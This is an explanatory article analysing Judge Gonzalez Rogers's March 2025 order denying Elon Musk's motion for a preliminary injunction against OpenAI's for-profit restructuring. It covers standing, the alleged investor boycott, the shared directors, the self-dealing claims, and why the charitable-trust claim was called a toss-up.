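# The March 2025 ruling that refused to block OpenAI's for-profit restructuring (Musk v. Altman)

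## The lawsuit, the request and the test for a preliminary injunction

On 4 March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal district court in Oakland, California, refused to block OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from becoming a for-profit business while Elon Musk's lawsuit against it was pending. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $44 million, and argued that his gifts bound it to remain a charity. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she called his chances on that claim a toss-up, which was not enough to justify blocking the company's plans. She offered an early trial on the claim instead.

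### OpenAI's structure and the plan to change it

OpenAI began in December 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco (the OpenAI nonprofit). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, the chief legal officers of those states, supervise charities incorporated or based there. At first, the organization did research and had no products to sell. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, a statement of 27 December, OpenAI (2024) put its cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Musk resigned in February 2018.

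By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need about $10 billion, far more than donors would give, so they created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could take profits up to a cap, and the rest was to go to the nonprofit. The arm raised a little over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft. By the time of the lawsuit it had grown into a network of about twenty companies, still controlled by the nonprofit's board.

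The plan of late 2024 would have ended that control. *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (Reuters, 2024) reported in September that the core business would become a benefit corporation outside the control of the nonprofit's board, and that the nonprofit would keep a minority stake. In a December statement, OpenAI said that its for-profit arm would become a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI's reason was again the need for capital, since investors willing to provide as much as it now needed wanted ordinary shares. Not For Private Gain's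 *November update*, written by a campaign group, describes the same proposal more critically, as a typical public benefit corporation beside a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety.

Musk's lawyers called the restructuring a conversion. After the ruling, OpenAI (2025) replied that no "conversion" of the nonprofit was planned, since the nonprofit would survive and hold a significant stake. That is accurate about the legal entity, but a charity that owns a minority of a business's shares is in a very different position from one that controls the business, and OpenAI's reply does not address the difference.

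### From the state suit to the amended complaint

Musk first sued in February 2024, in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. He alleged that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, had agreed that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, develop its technology for the public and keep its code open. He dropped the case in June, the day before a hearing. ABC News reported in *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation* that most legal experts had thought the claims unlikely to succeed. His lawyers withdrew the suit "without prejudice", which left him free to file again, as Bloomberg Law noted in *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024).

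He did so on 5 August 2024, this time in federal court, with a complaint that made 15 claims in 83 pages. The amended complaint, filed on 14 November, made 26 claims in 107 pages, according to Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024). The claims included breach of contract, fraud, antitrust violations, false advertising and racketeering. The 20th claim, breach of charitable trust, alleged that OpenAI had an enforceable duty to use Musk's gifts for a charitable purpose and had broken that duty.

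The amended complaint also added plaintiffs and defendants. xAI, the AI company Musk had started in 2023, joined as a plaintiff, as did Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who sued "derivatively", meaning on behalf of the OpenAI nonprofit. The new defendants were Microsoft, Reid Hoffman (who had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI), Deannah Templeton (a Microsoft executive who had been a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board) and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California. The plaintiffs had asked Bonta to join their side, and named him as a defendant because he had not answered.

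Musk's lawyers gave three reasons for the new filing in the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2024). They said the conversion was now "in full swing", with investment banks hired and a two-year deadline to finish it. They alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft were extracting promises from investors not to fund competitors. They also said OpenAI's safety practices had got worse, with researchers resigning and whole safety teams dissolved.

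### What the motion asked the court to forbid

Two weeks later, on 29 November, the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that forbids or freezes conduct until the court decides the case. Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024), in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, did not rely on all 26 claims. They chose the ones for which, in their view, the public record alone already showed illegal conduct, and built four requests on them. The defendants were to stop:

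1. making or enforcing agreements not to invest in OpenAI's competitors, such as xAI (a claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal ban on agreements in restraint of trade);
2. sharing directors between Microsoft and OpenAI, or benefiting from sensitive information obtained that way (section 8 of the Clayton Act, which bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies);
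3. furthering the conversion of the OpenAI nonprofit to a for-profit enterprise, or transferring any material assets, including intellectual property, that the nonprofit, its subsidiaries or its affiliates held (breach of charitable trust);
4. causing the nonprofit to do business with any entity in which a defendant had a material financial interest (California's statute on self-dealing by the directors of charities).

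The third request made the news, and the restructuring depended on its outcome. All four were drafted very broadly, each covering anything done "directly or indirectly" that merely tended to have the forbidden effect. The fourth may have been the broadest. Toberoff and Parkkinen counted OpenAI's own for-profit arm among the entities in which Altman had an interest, and they wanted the injunction to stop that arm from accepting further funding. OpenAI had closed a $6.6 billion funding round that October and was saying publicly that it needed more, so a ban on new investment would have been considerably more disruptive than a pause.

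Musk's lawyers argued against waiting for trial because a finished conversion would be "grievously costly" to undo. OpenAI's investors were still few and sophisticated, they said. If it took money from many smaller ones or sold shares to the public, a court that later found the conversion unlawful would have to take the company apart, harming innocent investors. The lawyers cited the collapse of Sunwest Management, a $1.2 billion enterprise with 1,200 investors. Unwinding it took a federal court in Oregon nearly ten years and cost $155 million, and many investors never got all their money back. The lawyers also argued that OpenAI was spending so fast that it might have nothing left to pay damages.

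In the plaintiffs' reply brief, Musk also argued that OpenAI had "not received, and may never obtain, proper approvals" from the two attorneys general, and that the court should step in until it did, as OpenAI (2026) later recounted in a court filing. But the need for these approvals also weakened the case for an injunction, because the transaction was unlikely to close quickly while it waited for them and the attorneys general had their own powers to stop it.

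### The Winter test and the sliding scale

A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction in federal court must satisfy the four-part Winter test, named after the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The plaintiff has the burden of proof on every part.

The plaintiff must show a likelihood of success on the merits, meaning that it will probably win the case itself. Relying mostly on old emails and corporate documents, Musk therefore had to persuade the judge that his donations came with enforceable conditions and that OpenAI was breaking them.

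The plaintiff must also show that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money paid after trial could not put right. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that a conversion would be difficult to unwind. They also argued that if investors stayed away from xAI during the industry's formative years, nobody could work out afterwards how successful the company might have been, so no award of damages could fully compensate it.

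The judge next weighs the balance of hardships, also called the balance of equities, by comparing what each side stands to lose if the order turns out to be a mistake. The plaintiffs described OpenAI's loss as "some delay" in its restructuring, while OpenAI said it would be much greater.

Finally, the injunction must be in the public interest. The motion cited competition, safety and the tax benefits OpenAI had received as a charity. It argued that the public would benefit if OpenAI slowed down, even if the company had not broken the law.

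The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the court in Oakland, allows a second route, which it set out in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* in 2011. On this sliding scale, a stronger showing on one part of the test can make up for a weaker showing on another. A plaintiff who cannot prove that it will probably win may still get an injunction if it raises "serious questions" on the merits and the hardships tip sharply in its favor. Irreparable harm must still be likely, and the order must still serve the public interest. A plaintiff with neither a fair chance of winning nor questions serious enough to litigate cannot get an injunction, however severe the harm. Toberoff and Parkkinen argued that their clients qualified by either route. The second mattered because under it a close call on the merits does not by itself defeat the motion.

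Courts call a preliminary injunction extraordinary relief because the defendant must obey it before the plaintiff has proved its case. At that stage, the two sides have not exchanged all their evidence and no witness has been cross-examined at trial. The Supreme Court said in *Winter* that such an order is "never awarded as of right". Gonzalez Rogers similarly said that Musk's motion sought "the ultimate relief of the case on an expedited basis", on a thin record and without a trial.

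### The opposition and the hearing

OpenAI filed its opposition on 13 December 2024. *OpenAI Slams Musk's 'Evidence-Free' Bid To Block For-Profit* (Berg, 2024) quoted OpenAI as calling the motion "just another evidence-free effort to harass a competitor". On hardship, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the order would cripple the company's business and mission and benefit Musk and xAI. In a separate filing, Microsoft maintained that it and OpenAI were independent companies that competed vigorously (Reuters, *OpenAI fires back at Elon Musk bid to block for-profit conversion*). The same day, OpenAI published a post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), claiming that Musk had agreed in 2017 that a for-profit was the next step, and had then demanded majority equity, "absolute control" and the post of chief executive.

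The court postponed its January hearing on the motion after Marc Toberoff, Musk's lead lawyer, lost his house in the Pacific Palisades wildfire. The hearing took place on 4 February 2025 and lasted three hours. According to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025), Gonzalez Rogers opened by asking Toberoff when he would be ready for trial. When he objected that the hearing was about the injunction, she answered that she did not grant injunctions "unless I know what the endgame is". She had last granted one in 2020, in the App Store case between Epic Games and Apple, and only in part. The trial in that case followed within eight months.

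The judge disliked how broad the requests were, telling Toberoff that his wording "would effectively have me running the business". She was also puzzled that anyone would give $45 million "on a handshake". Toberoff replied that Musk and Altman had been close at the time, and that their emails and texts made the terms clear.

The judge told Toberoff that it was "a stretch" to claim irreparable harm in a case of "billionaires versus billionaires". *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025) presented the remark as a comment on the conversion. In Law360's fuller account, she made it after an argument about whether OpenAI's rivals could still find investors, and just after noting that Musk had already raised $11 billion. The second reading seems better, because ample funding makes it hard for a competitor to show that it cannot survive until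 trial, but has no bearing on whether charitable assets can be recovered once they are gone.

The judge still found the state-law claims likely plausible, though she was "not so sure" about the antitrust ones. She ordered OpenAI to produce a sworn declaration from Altman about what he had told investors. "It is plausible that what Mr. Musk is saying is true," she said, adding that he would have to take the stand. She said "something is going to trial in this case," though she expected to throw out part of it first.

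The difficulty was the trial date. By the end of the discussion, Ortutay and O'Brien reported, a trial looked unlikely before June 2026 and more likely in early 2027. The amended complaint had described a two-year deadline for the conversion, which would run out in late 2026. If the trial was held in 2027, OpenAI could have finished restructuring before it began.

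## Who had the right to sue, and the three requests that failed

Gonzalez Rogers ruled a month after the hearing. Of the four requests, only the one to block the restructuring depended on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, and she denied the other three without deciding that question. Two of them failed because none of the plaintiffs had standing, a person's legal right to bring a particular claim. The third, about OpenAI's investors, failed mainly for lack of evidence, though she also ruled that Musk had no claim of his own.

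A plaintiff in federal court must show an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. Some laws add further conditions. In an antitrust case, the injury must result from what makes the conduct unlawful, and California's statute on self-dealing in charities lists who may sue. A defendant who broke the law may therefore still win if the plaintiff had no right to sue.

### The alleged funding boycott

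The first request concerned OpenAI's October 2024 funding round. Toberoff and Parkkinen alleged that OpenAI had accepted investors only if they agreed not to fund its competitors, including xAI and Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They called this the "fund no competitors" edict.

The Sherman Act forbids only unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts usually decide what is unreasonable by studying the market and the restraint's effects on it. They condemn a few practices "per se", without that inquiry, because those practices almost always harm competition. Some group boycotts fall into this category, and the plaintiffs relied mainly on two versions.

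In a classic boycott, competitors agree to cut a rival off from something it needs, for example by persuading suppliers not to sell to it. The plaintiffs described OpenAI and Microsoft as the competitors and the investors as suppliers of capital. Microsoft had put about $750 million into the same round.

In a hub-and-spoke boycott, one dominant firm (the hub) presses firms at another level of the supply chain (the spokes) not to deal with its rival. Courts treat this as illegal in itself, or per se, only if the spokes agreed with one another. The plaintiffs had no record of an agreement among OpenAI's investors, so they asked the judge to infer one. They argued that an investor who gave up the chance to back xAI while others kept theirs would be worse off, so none would accept that condition without expecting the rest to accept it too. The inference is not very strong, because the plaintiffs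 themselves said the round was oversubscribed, and an investor might well have given up xAI to get a share of OpenAI, whatever the others did.

OpenAI and Microsoft denied any unlawful agreement and said that funding for AI companies remained plentiful, according to Law360's *Altman, Microsoft Downplay Market Power In Musk Injunction Move* (2024). OpenAI also said it preferred investors who did not back its rivals because investors who help guide a young company see its confidential information, and could misuse it if they were also involved in a competitor.

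The plaintiffs' evidence was three news articles, from the Financial Times, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. A judge may consider hearsay at this stage, but Gonzalez Rogers gave the articles little weight. xAI admitted that it could not produce a declaration from a single investor to confirm its theory. It filed some declarations with its reply brief, including one from its chief financial officer, who said that one investor had told him about the edict and another had refused to invest in xAI because of it. The judge disregarded these because they were late, and said they would not have changed the result anyway, since they were hearsay or merely described the customary investment atmosphere.

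Against this, OpenAI submitted a sworn declaration from Altman that had come out of the hearing. Foretek (2025) reported it two days later in *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'*. Altman said he had told no investor in the October round that investing in OpenAI meant forgoing its competitors, and that to his knowledge nobody else at OpenAI had either. The restriction covered only certain investors who would have continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information. They would lose that access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. On this account, an investor could take an active stake in xAI and still own part of OpenAI. Altman was not a neutral witness, and his declaration confirms that backing a rival had consequences for some investors. But it was sworn, first-hand evidence, and the plaintiffs had nothing comparable.

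The judge held that Musk personally had no standing because he had shown no harm to himself of the kind that antitrust law exists to prevent. He and xAI were legally separate, and his lawyer confirmed at the hearing that he was not arguing otherwise. The judge dismissed Musk's own Sherman Act claim and considered the request as xAI's alone.

xAI did no better. It had no evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a boycott, and a close business relationship between them was not enough to prove one. The judge took no position on what had actually happened in the funding round, and called the eventual outcome "debatable". xAI also failed to show irreparable harm, because it had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. Its argument that an early lead in AI is hard to overcome rested on one remark by Microsoft's chief executive about OpenAI's "two-year lead".

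### Shared directors

The Clayton Act's ban on shared directors applies whether or not the overlap has harmed competition. Hoffman had been on Microsoft's board since 2017 and sat on OpenAI's from March 2018 to March 2023. Templeton was an observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. Toberoff and Parkkinen conceded that no court seemed to have decided whether a non-voting observer counts as a director. They argued that Templeton should count as one because an observer has access to the same confidential information as a director.

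Both Hoffman and Templeton had left by the time the plaintiffs made this claim. The original complaint of August 2024 did not mention section 8. The claim first appeared in the amended complaint in November, four months after Templeton left, and OpenAI argued that there was no longer a live dispute.

In response, the plaintiffs cited *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.*, a 1953 Supreme Court case. A director had resigned soon after the government sued, but the Supreme Court refused to treat the case as over. Otherwise, a defendant could stop when sued, have the case dismissed and then resume the same conduct. A defendant who stops after the suit begins must therefore show that the conduct will not recur.

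Gonzalez Rogers held that this rule can only preserve a case that was valid when filed. She relied on two later Supreme Court decisions, *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) and *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). Under these decisions, a plaintiff who wants an order about future conduct must show at the outset that the harm is continuing or about to happen. An order forbidding conduct that ended before the suit does not help the plaintiff unless there is a real threat that the conduct will resume.

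The plaintiffs' evidence of such a threat was a set of articles and interviews in which Hoffman sounded unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board. The judge found this insufficient. The plaintiffs also said that the resignation had come only under suspicion from regulators, but she saw no concrete evidence of this. Fortune (2025) reported that Templeton lost her seat as US antitrust enforcers were voicing concerns about such arrangements, but proof of regulatory pressure would hardly have shown that Microsoft was about to send someone back.

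The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission had urged a different approach in a filing on 10 January. Their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) took no position on the facts but asked the judge not to hold that a resignation by itself ends a section 8 claim. The agencies relied on *TRW v. FTC*, a 1981 Ninth Circuit decision that let a case continue even though the director had resigned before the regulator filed its complaint and had sworn to avoid unlawful directorships in future. They also argued that confidential information can distort competition for as long as a rival holds it, and that an observer can count as a director. On boycotts, they said that a tacit agreement is enough, and that it is no defense that the victim can find money elsewhere.

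Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* suggested that the agencies' filing could make it harder for OpenAI to fight the injunction. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson, joined by fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported the filing but would have left out its argument that shared directors may also violate the FTC's own statute against unfair competition.

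Gonzalez Rogers never mentioned the government's statement and answered only part of it. She addressed *TRW*, saying she could not accept the plaintiffs' argument from it without contradicting the later Supreme Court decisions. In *Steel Co.*, the government had argued that courts should presume future injury even when a defendant stopped the conduct before the suit, and the Supreme Court called this "an immense and unacceptable stretch".

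The judge did not discuss the confidential information, which was the agencies' stronger argument. The passage she quoted from *Steel Co.* does not rule out a suit over past conduct that has "continuing, present adverse effects", and a competitor still using another company's secrets could be such an effect. But the plaintiffs had little evidence of this. It included interviews in which Hoffman referred to things he knew about OpenAI, and Templeton's profile on Microsoft's website, which praised her team's work with OpenAI. Because the claim failed on standing, the judge did not need to decide whether an observer counts as a director.

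The judge's treatment of the alleged boycott fits the government's statement better. She considered the $11 billion xAI had raised when deciding whether the company faced irreparable harm, and did not suggest that successful fundraising would make a boycott lawful. But she stressed that there was no "direct evidence" of an agreement, and did not examine in detail the plaintiffs' argument that the investors' conduct implied one.

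She dismissed the section 8 claim altogether.

### Self-dealing

The fourth request rested on section 5233 of California's Corporations Code. With some exceptions, the section treats a transaction as self-dealing if a charity is a party and one of its directors has a material financial interest in the transaction. Toberoff and Parkkinen listed nine examples, all involving Altman. They alleged that in 2019 he caused OpenAI to contract for $51 million of computer chips from Rain AI, in which he had a stake. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay Reddit for its content, and Altman's Reddit shares rose in value by hundreds of millions of dollars. They also cited a planned purchase of electricity from Helion Energy, another of his investments, and the restructuring itself.

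The judge did not examine any of these deals because the statute limits who may sue over them. The attorney general may sue. The charity itself, a member, a director, an officer or a "relator" (a private person whom the attorney general authorizes to sue) may also do so, but only if the attorney general is a party to the case, which is why the plaintiffs needed Bonta in theirs. Members of a nonprofit choose its directors, much as shareholders do in a company. Musk was a member until February 2018, and Zilis was one from March 2019 to March 2023.

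Their lawyers argued that former members qualify. A related provision, section 5710, requires a member who sues to allege that he or she "was a member at the time of the transaction", and the lawyers read the past tense as covering people who had since left. They also cited *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that directors of a nonprofit who have already sued may continue the suit after losing their seats.

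Gonzalez Rogers held that past membership was "insufficient as a matter of law". She gave little reasoning, but the statute's text supports her. Section 5710 governs suits by "any member", and the past-tense phrase adds a condition for those members, which prevents someone from joining a charity to sue over old deals. *Turner* helps directors who still held their seats when they sued, but Musk had left years before suing and Zilis months before. The ruling leaves few people able to sue, and directors and officers seldom sue their own chief executive, so in practice enforcement falls largely to the attorney general.

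Musk and Zilis had asked Bonta to make them relators, and he had not replied by the time of the ruling. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) informed the court that he had refused, in a decision served on 14 April. By then the judge had dismissed the self-dealing claim, and on 1 May she dismissed the remaining claims brought on the nonprofit's behalf, again for lack of standing. A year later, when Musk proposed that any money he won should go to the nonprofit, OpenAI (2026) relied on both rulings to argue that he had no right to bring such a claim.

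Altman's investments came up again at the trial in May 2026. Musk's lawyers showed a document listing Altman's stakes, worth more than $2 billion, in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Altman testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies he had invested in.

### Musk's standing on the trust claim

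OpenAI also challenged Musk's standing on the charitable-trust claim, but the judge rejected that challenge. California lets a person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in a charitable trust's assets sue to enforce the trust. Musk had held no position at OpenAI for years, so the judge said his standing had to come from an interest in its assets.

Traditionally, donors had no such interest, and the attorney general was responsible for enforcing the terms of their gifts. The second edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, doesn't allow the settlor, the person whose gift creates the trust, to sue, but the third edition does. Musk's lawyers also cited a 2005 California appeals court ruling that a donor who had given $1 million for a chair at UCLA's medical school could enforce the terms even if the gift had created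 a charitable trust. In footnote 11 of her order, Gonzalez Rogers followed "the modern trend". She found Musk's standing as a settlor sufficient "for purposes of this motion" and refused to dismiss the claim for lack of standing.

Some commentators nevertheless thought the ruling was mainly about standing. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, argued in The Obsolete Newsletter that the judge was unsure whether Musk had standing, and had in effect written that the injunction would be justified if he clearly did. A former OpenAI employee told Lovely that all the emphasis in the denial was on standing, and that if Musk was found to have it, his chances on the merits were "definitely over 75%". If this reading were right, the attorneys general, who certainly have standing, could bring the same case and would probably win.

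The order does not support this reading. The judge called the "likelihood of success on the merits" a toss-up, and she described the unresolved question as whether a charitable trust was created. She discussed standing on this claim only in the footnote, where she began by noting that the defendants "also" challenge it, and she decided the point in Musk's favor. Even the passage that Lovely quoted as the key to the ruling opens with the words "if a trust was created". Three days after the decision, Fortune (2025) correctly identified the open question as whether Musk had struck a binding agreement with Altman and Brockman in the form of a charitable trust.

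The two issues are connected, which may explain the confusion. Musk could sue as a settlor only if he had created a trust, so a finding that no trust existed would have defeated both his claim and the basis for his standing. But the doubt was about what he and OpenAI had agreed, and anyone else suing over the same donations would have faced it too. Lovely may still be right that the attorneys general were better placed than Musk, since they can enforce the purposes in OpenAI's charter without relying on his emails. The 75% estimate is harder to defend, because the judge had not come close to deciding the merits for Musk.

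OpenAI (2025) challenged Musk's standing again that October, when it asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that he had not made the cash donations himself. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in January 2026. According to Briefly's *It Looks Like Elon Musk's Suit Against OpenAI Over Abandoned Nonprofit Mission*, she found that Musk had standing even though he had given $38 million through an intermediary.

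## The charitable-trust claim and why the judge called it a toss-up

Gonzalez Rogers accepted that Musk could sue over his donations, so his third request depended on what he and OpenAI had agreed about the money. He had given more than $44 million, a figure she treated as undisputed, though AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* puts it at about $38 million. There was no gift agreement, so she had to decide from old emails whether the donations came with enforceable terms.

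### Trusts, conditional gifts and plain donations

Under California law, a gift to a charity may create a trust, carry a condition or do neither. Which of these applies depends mainly on what the donor intended and how clearly the donor showed it.

A charitable trust needs property, a charitable purpose and some sign that the donor meant to create a trust. The charity must use the property for that purpose, and a court can make it do so. A charity owns a conditional gift outright but forfeits it to the donor, or to someone the donor has named, if it breaks the condition. A plain donation has no terms of its own. The charity must still pursue the purposes in its charter, but enforcing those is mainly the attorney general's job.

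*L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (Vogel, 2005), the California appeals court decision that Musk's lawyers relied on, illustrates the distinction. In July 2000 a foundation gave $1 million for a chair in cardiothoracic surgery at UCLA's medical school. Under the agreement both sides signed, the holder had to be a trained cardiac surgeon active in research, and UCLA had to send the donor accounts every year. If UCLA broke the terms, the money would go to the University of California's medical school in San Francisco. The donor sued in 2003, alleging that UCLA had given the chair to someone unqualified. UCLA answered that the gift had created a charitable trust, which only the attorney general could enforce. The court held that it was a conditional gift, which the donor could enforce, because UCLA would lose the money if it broke the terms.

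Toberoff and Parkkinen told Gonzalez Rogers that this gift was "in no material way different" from Musk's. But UCLA had signed a document that set out what it had to do and what would happen if it didn't, and OpenAI had signed no such document. The cases were also at different stages. UCLA had asked for judgment before anyone had presented evidence, so the appeals court had to read any ambiguity in the donor's favor, and Vogel warned that evidence might later change the answer. Musk wanted an order before trial, which put the burden on him.

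Gonzalez Rogers quoted the UCLA decision for the rule that courts prefer to find a trust rather than a conditional gift, because forfeiture is harsh and a donor who wants the public to benefit usually prefers an enforceable duty. The rule helps a donor who has already shown that the gift came with terms much more than one whose gift may have been a plain donation.

### What Musk's emails show

Toberoff and Parkkinen argued that Musk donated to OpenAI on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit, own the technology it developed, and build safe and largely open-source AI. They said he had made this clear by 20 September 2017.

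The early emails support the general idea. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all". That December, Musk drafted an announcement describing OpenAI as "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". The draft is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released by the two sides. In April 2016 Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI because nobody should control AI alone.

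These messages show that the founders shared a charitable purpose, but they contain little about the terms of Musk's gifts. Two of the other messages Gonzalez Rogers listed were a note of congratulations and a complaint about competition from DeepMind, Google's AI lab. The record partly contradicts Musk on open source. Altman's proposal did not settle which work to publish. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as the technology advanced, and Musk answered, "Yup".

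The September 2017 exchange is much stronger evidence, because Musk's demand, Altman's reassurance and Musk's subsequent payment look a good deal like a bargain. Musk told Altman, Brockman and Sutskever to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI "until you have made a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk then gave at least another $10.275 million in cash, according to his lawyers.

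In a 22 September email that Gonzalez Rogers did not list, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to keep the nonprofit structure and knew they "would need to provide a guarantee" that they wouldn't go off and do something else. Later that day she reported that Altman was also happy to keep it. The founders seem to have understood that Musk wanted more than encouragement, but it is less clear whether they ever gave him the guarantee.

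Musk also did not make clear what he wanted the founders to guarantee. Toberoff and Parkkinen read "a firm commitment to stay" as meaning that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. But Musk had just told the founders they could leave and start something of their own, so he may have meant that they should stay at OpenAI. He did not say how long the commitment should last. He first stated this condition in September 2017, after giving roughly three-quarters of his total donations, so it could hardly apply to that money. For those earlier donations, he had to rely on vaguer emails from 2015 and 2016.

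### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's lawyers said there was no evidence that "Altman, Brockman, or OpenAI solicited his donations subject to these commitments". They also had evidence that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit in 2017, and OpenAI published much of it in a post on 13 December 2024.

Musk had doubted the nonprofit structure from the start. In November 2015 he wrote that it would probably be better to have an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit". In July 2017 Brockman told Zilis that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". A month later, after OpenAI's software beat leading players of the video game Dota 2, Musk said it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI".

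Six weeks of negotiation followed. Zilis and Brockman discussed Musk's wish for 50 to 60 percent of the shares, which he seemed unwilling to give up. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., which OpenAI describes as the structure Musk proposed for OpenAI.

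Five days later Sutskever and Brockman told him that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), the highly capable AI that OpenAI was trying to build. Musk replied nine minutes later with his ultimatum. In that context, it looks more like the anger of a negotiator who had just failed to get control than like a donor defending a charity, which is how it looks on its own.

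In context, an August 2017 email from Musk is also poor evidence that he wanted OpenAI to remain a charity. In it, he called a message from Zilis "very annoying" and wrote that the founders should go and start a company. Gonzalez Rogers described this as his response to a corporate structure that Altman and Brockman had proposed. Zilis's full message, in the email archive, is mostly a list of questions from Brockman and Sutskever about how much control and equity Musk would have in the for-profit and how much time he would give it.

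None of this rules out a trust. If Musk made nonprofit status a term of his later gifts and the founders accepted it, his motive doesn't matter much. A donor can discuss changing the terms of a gift without agreeing that the charity can change them alone. OpenAI says that when it sent Musk an advance copy of its announcement of the for-profit arm in March 2019, he asked only that the announcement make clear he had no financial interest in the arm. This suggests he could accept a for-profit under the nonprofit's control, but the 2024 plan would have ended that control.

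### The toss-up

Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called it "debatable" whether Musk's emails and social media posts amounted to a contract or a charitable trust. She rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence, writing that the emails described the founders' altruistic motives and included reassurances from Altman and Brockman "when they perceived Musk as upset".

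But she also found that the emails, "though highly suggestive", did not by themselves show that Musk would probably win. She weighed them against evidence in an exhibit to his own complaint, which implied that he had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. She concluded that the emails did not meet the "high burden" for a preliminary injunction and called his likelihood of success "a toss-up".

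Calling the claim a toss-up seems fair on the evidence the judge had. Much depended on what the founders had said to one another in person and what they thought they had promised, and no witness had yet testified about either at trial. But her reasoning takes up one paragraph. She did not say whether the case for a contract was stronger than the case for a trust. She also did not separate the gifts made before September 2017 from those made after it, though Musk might have had a good claim to about $10 million of his donations and a poor one to the rest.

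### Harm, hardship and the public interest

The judge called the other three parts of the Winter test "derivative of, and dependent on, the first". She still addressed them and found that each favored Musk if a trust existed.

She wrote that if there was a trust, preventing a breach of it would be in the public interest. She relied on OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, which said the nonprofit was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and its technology was to benefit the public. She agreed that the public would benefit from an injunction to the extent that a transfer to a for-profit put those aims at risk. This finding depends less on Musk's emails than the others do, since the certificates bound OpenAI whatever it had promised him.

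The judge wrote that if a trust was created, the balance of equities "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs ...". Altman and Brockman had said they had no intention of enriching themselves through OpenAI, so she saw nothing unfair in temporarily preserving its corporate form, provided the case moved quickly. She did not discuss OpenAI's argument that an injunction would cripple its business.

Her finding on irreparable harm is the hardest to follow. At the hearing, she asked Musk's lawyers whether the harm was that people should not be able to take tax deductions for gifts to a nonprofit that then puts the money to a for-profit's use, and they said yes. In the order, she agreed that there is "significant and irreparable harm" when a nonprofit uses public money to turn itself into a for-profit. She stated no condition, but she introduced this finding as similar to the earlier ones, so she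 probably meant it to depend on the existence of a trust too.

*A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, an essay by a pseudonymous non-lawyer, raises the obvious objection that lost tax revenue is money, which can be repaid. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law expert quoted in the essay, said the tax passage didn't really make sense to her either. Another problem is that the Winter test covers harm to the plaintiff, while lost tax revenue harms the public. Musk's lawyers made a better argument in their motion, that a completed conversion would be very hard to reverse.

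Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for safe AI, gave a different account of what the public stood to lose. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), filed on 27 December, supported only the request to block the restructuring. The court accepted the amicus brief, which is an argument from someone outside the case. Under Delaware law, the people who control a charity must advance its charitable goals, but the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the public benefit against "the pecuniary interests" of stockholders, and they owe the public itself no duty. Encode argued that OpenAI would therefore lose its legal obligation to put safety first, even if the new company kept the same mission.

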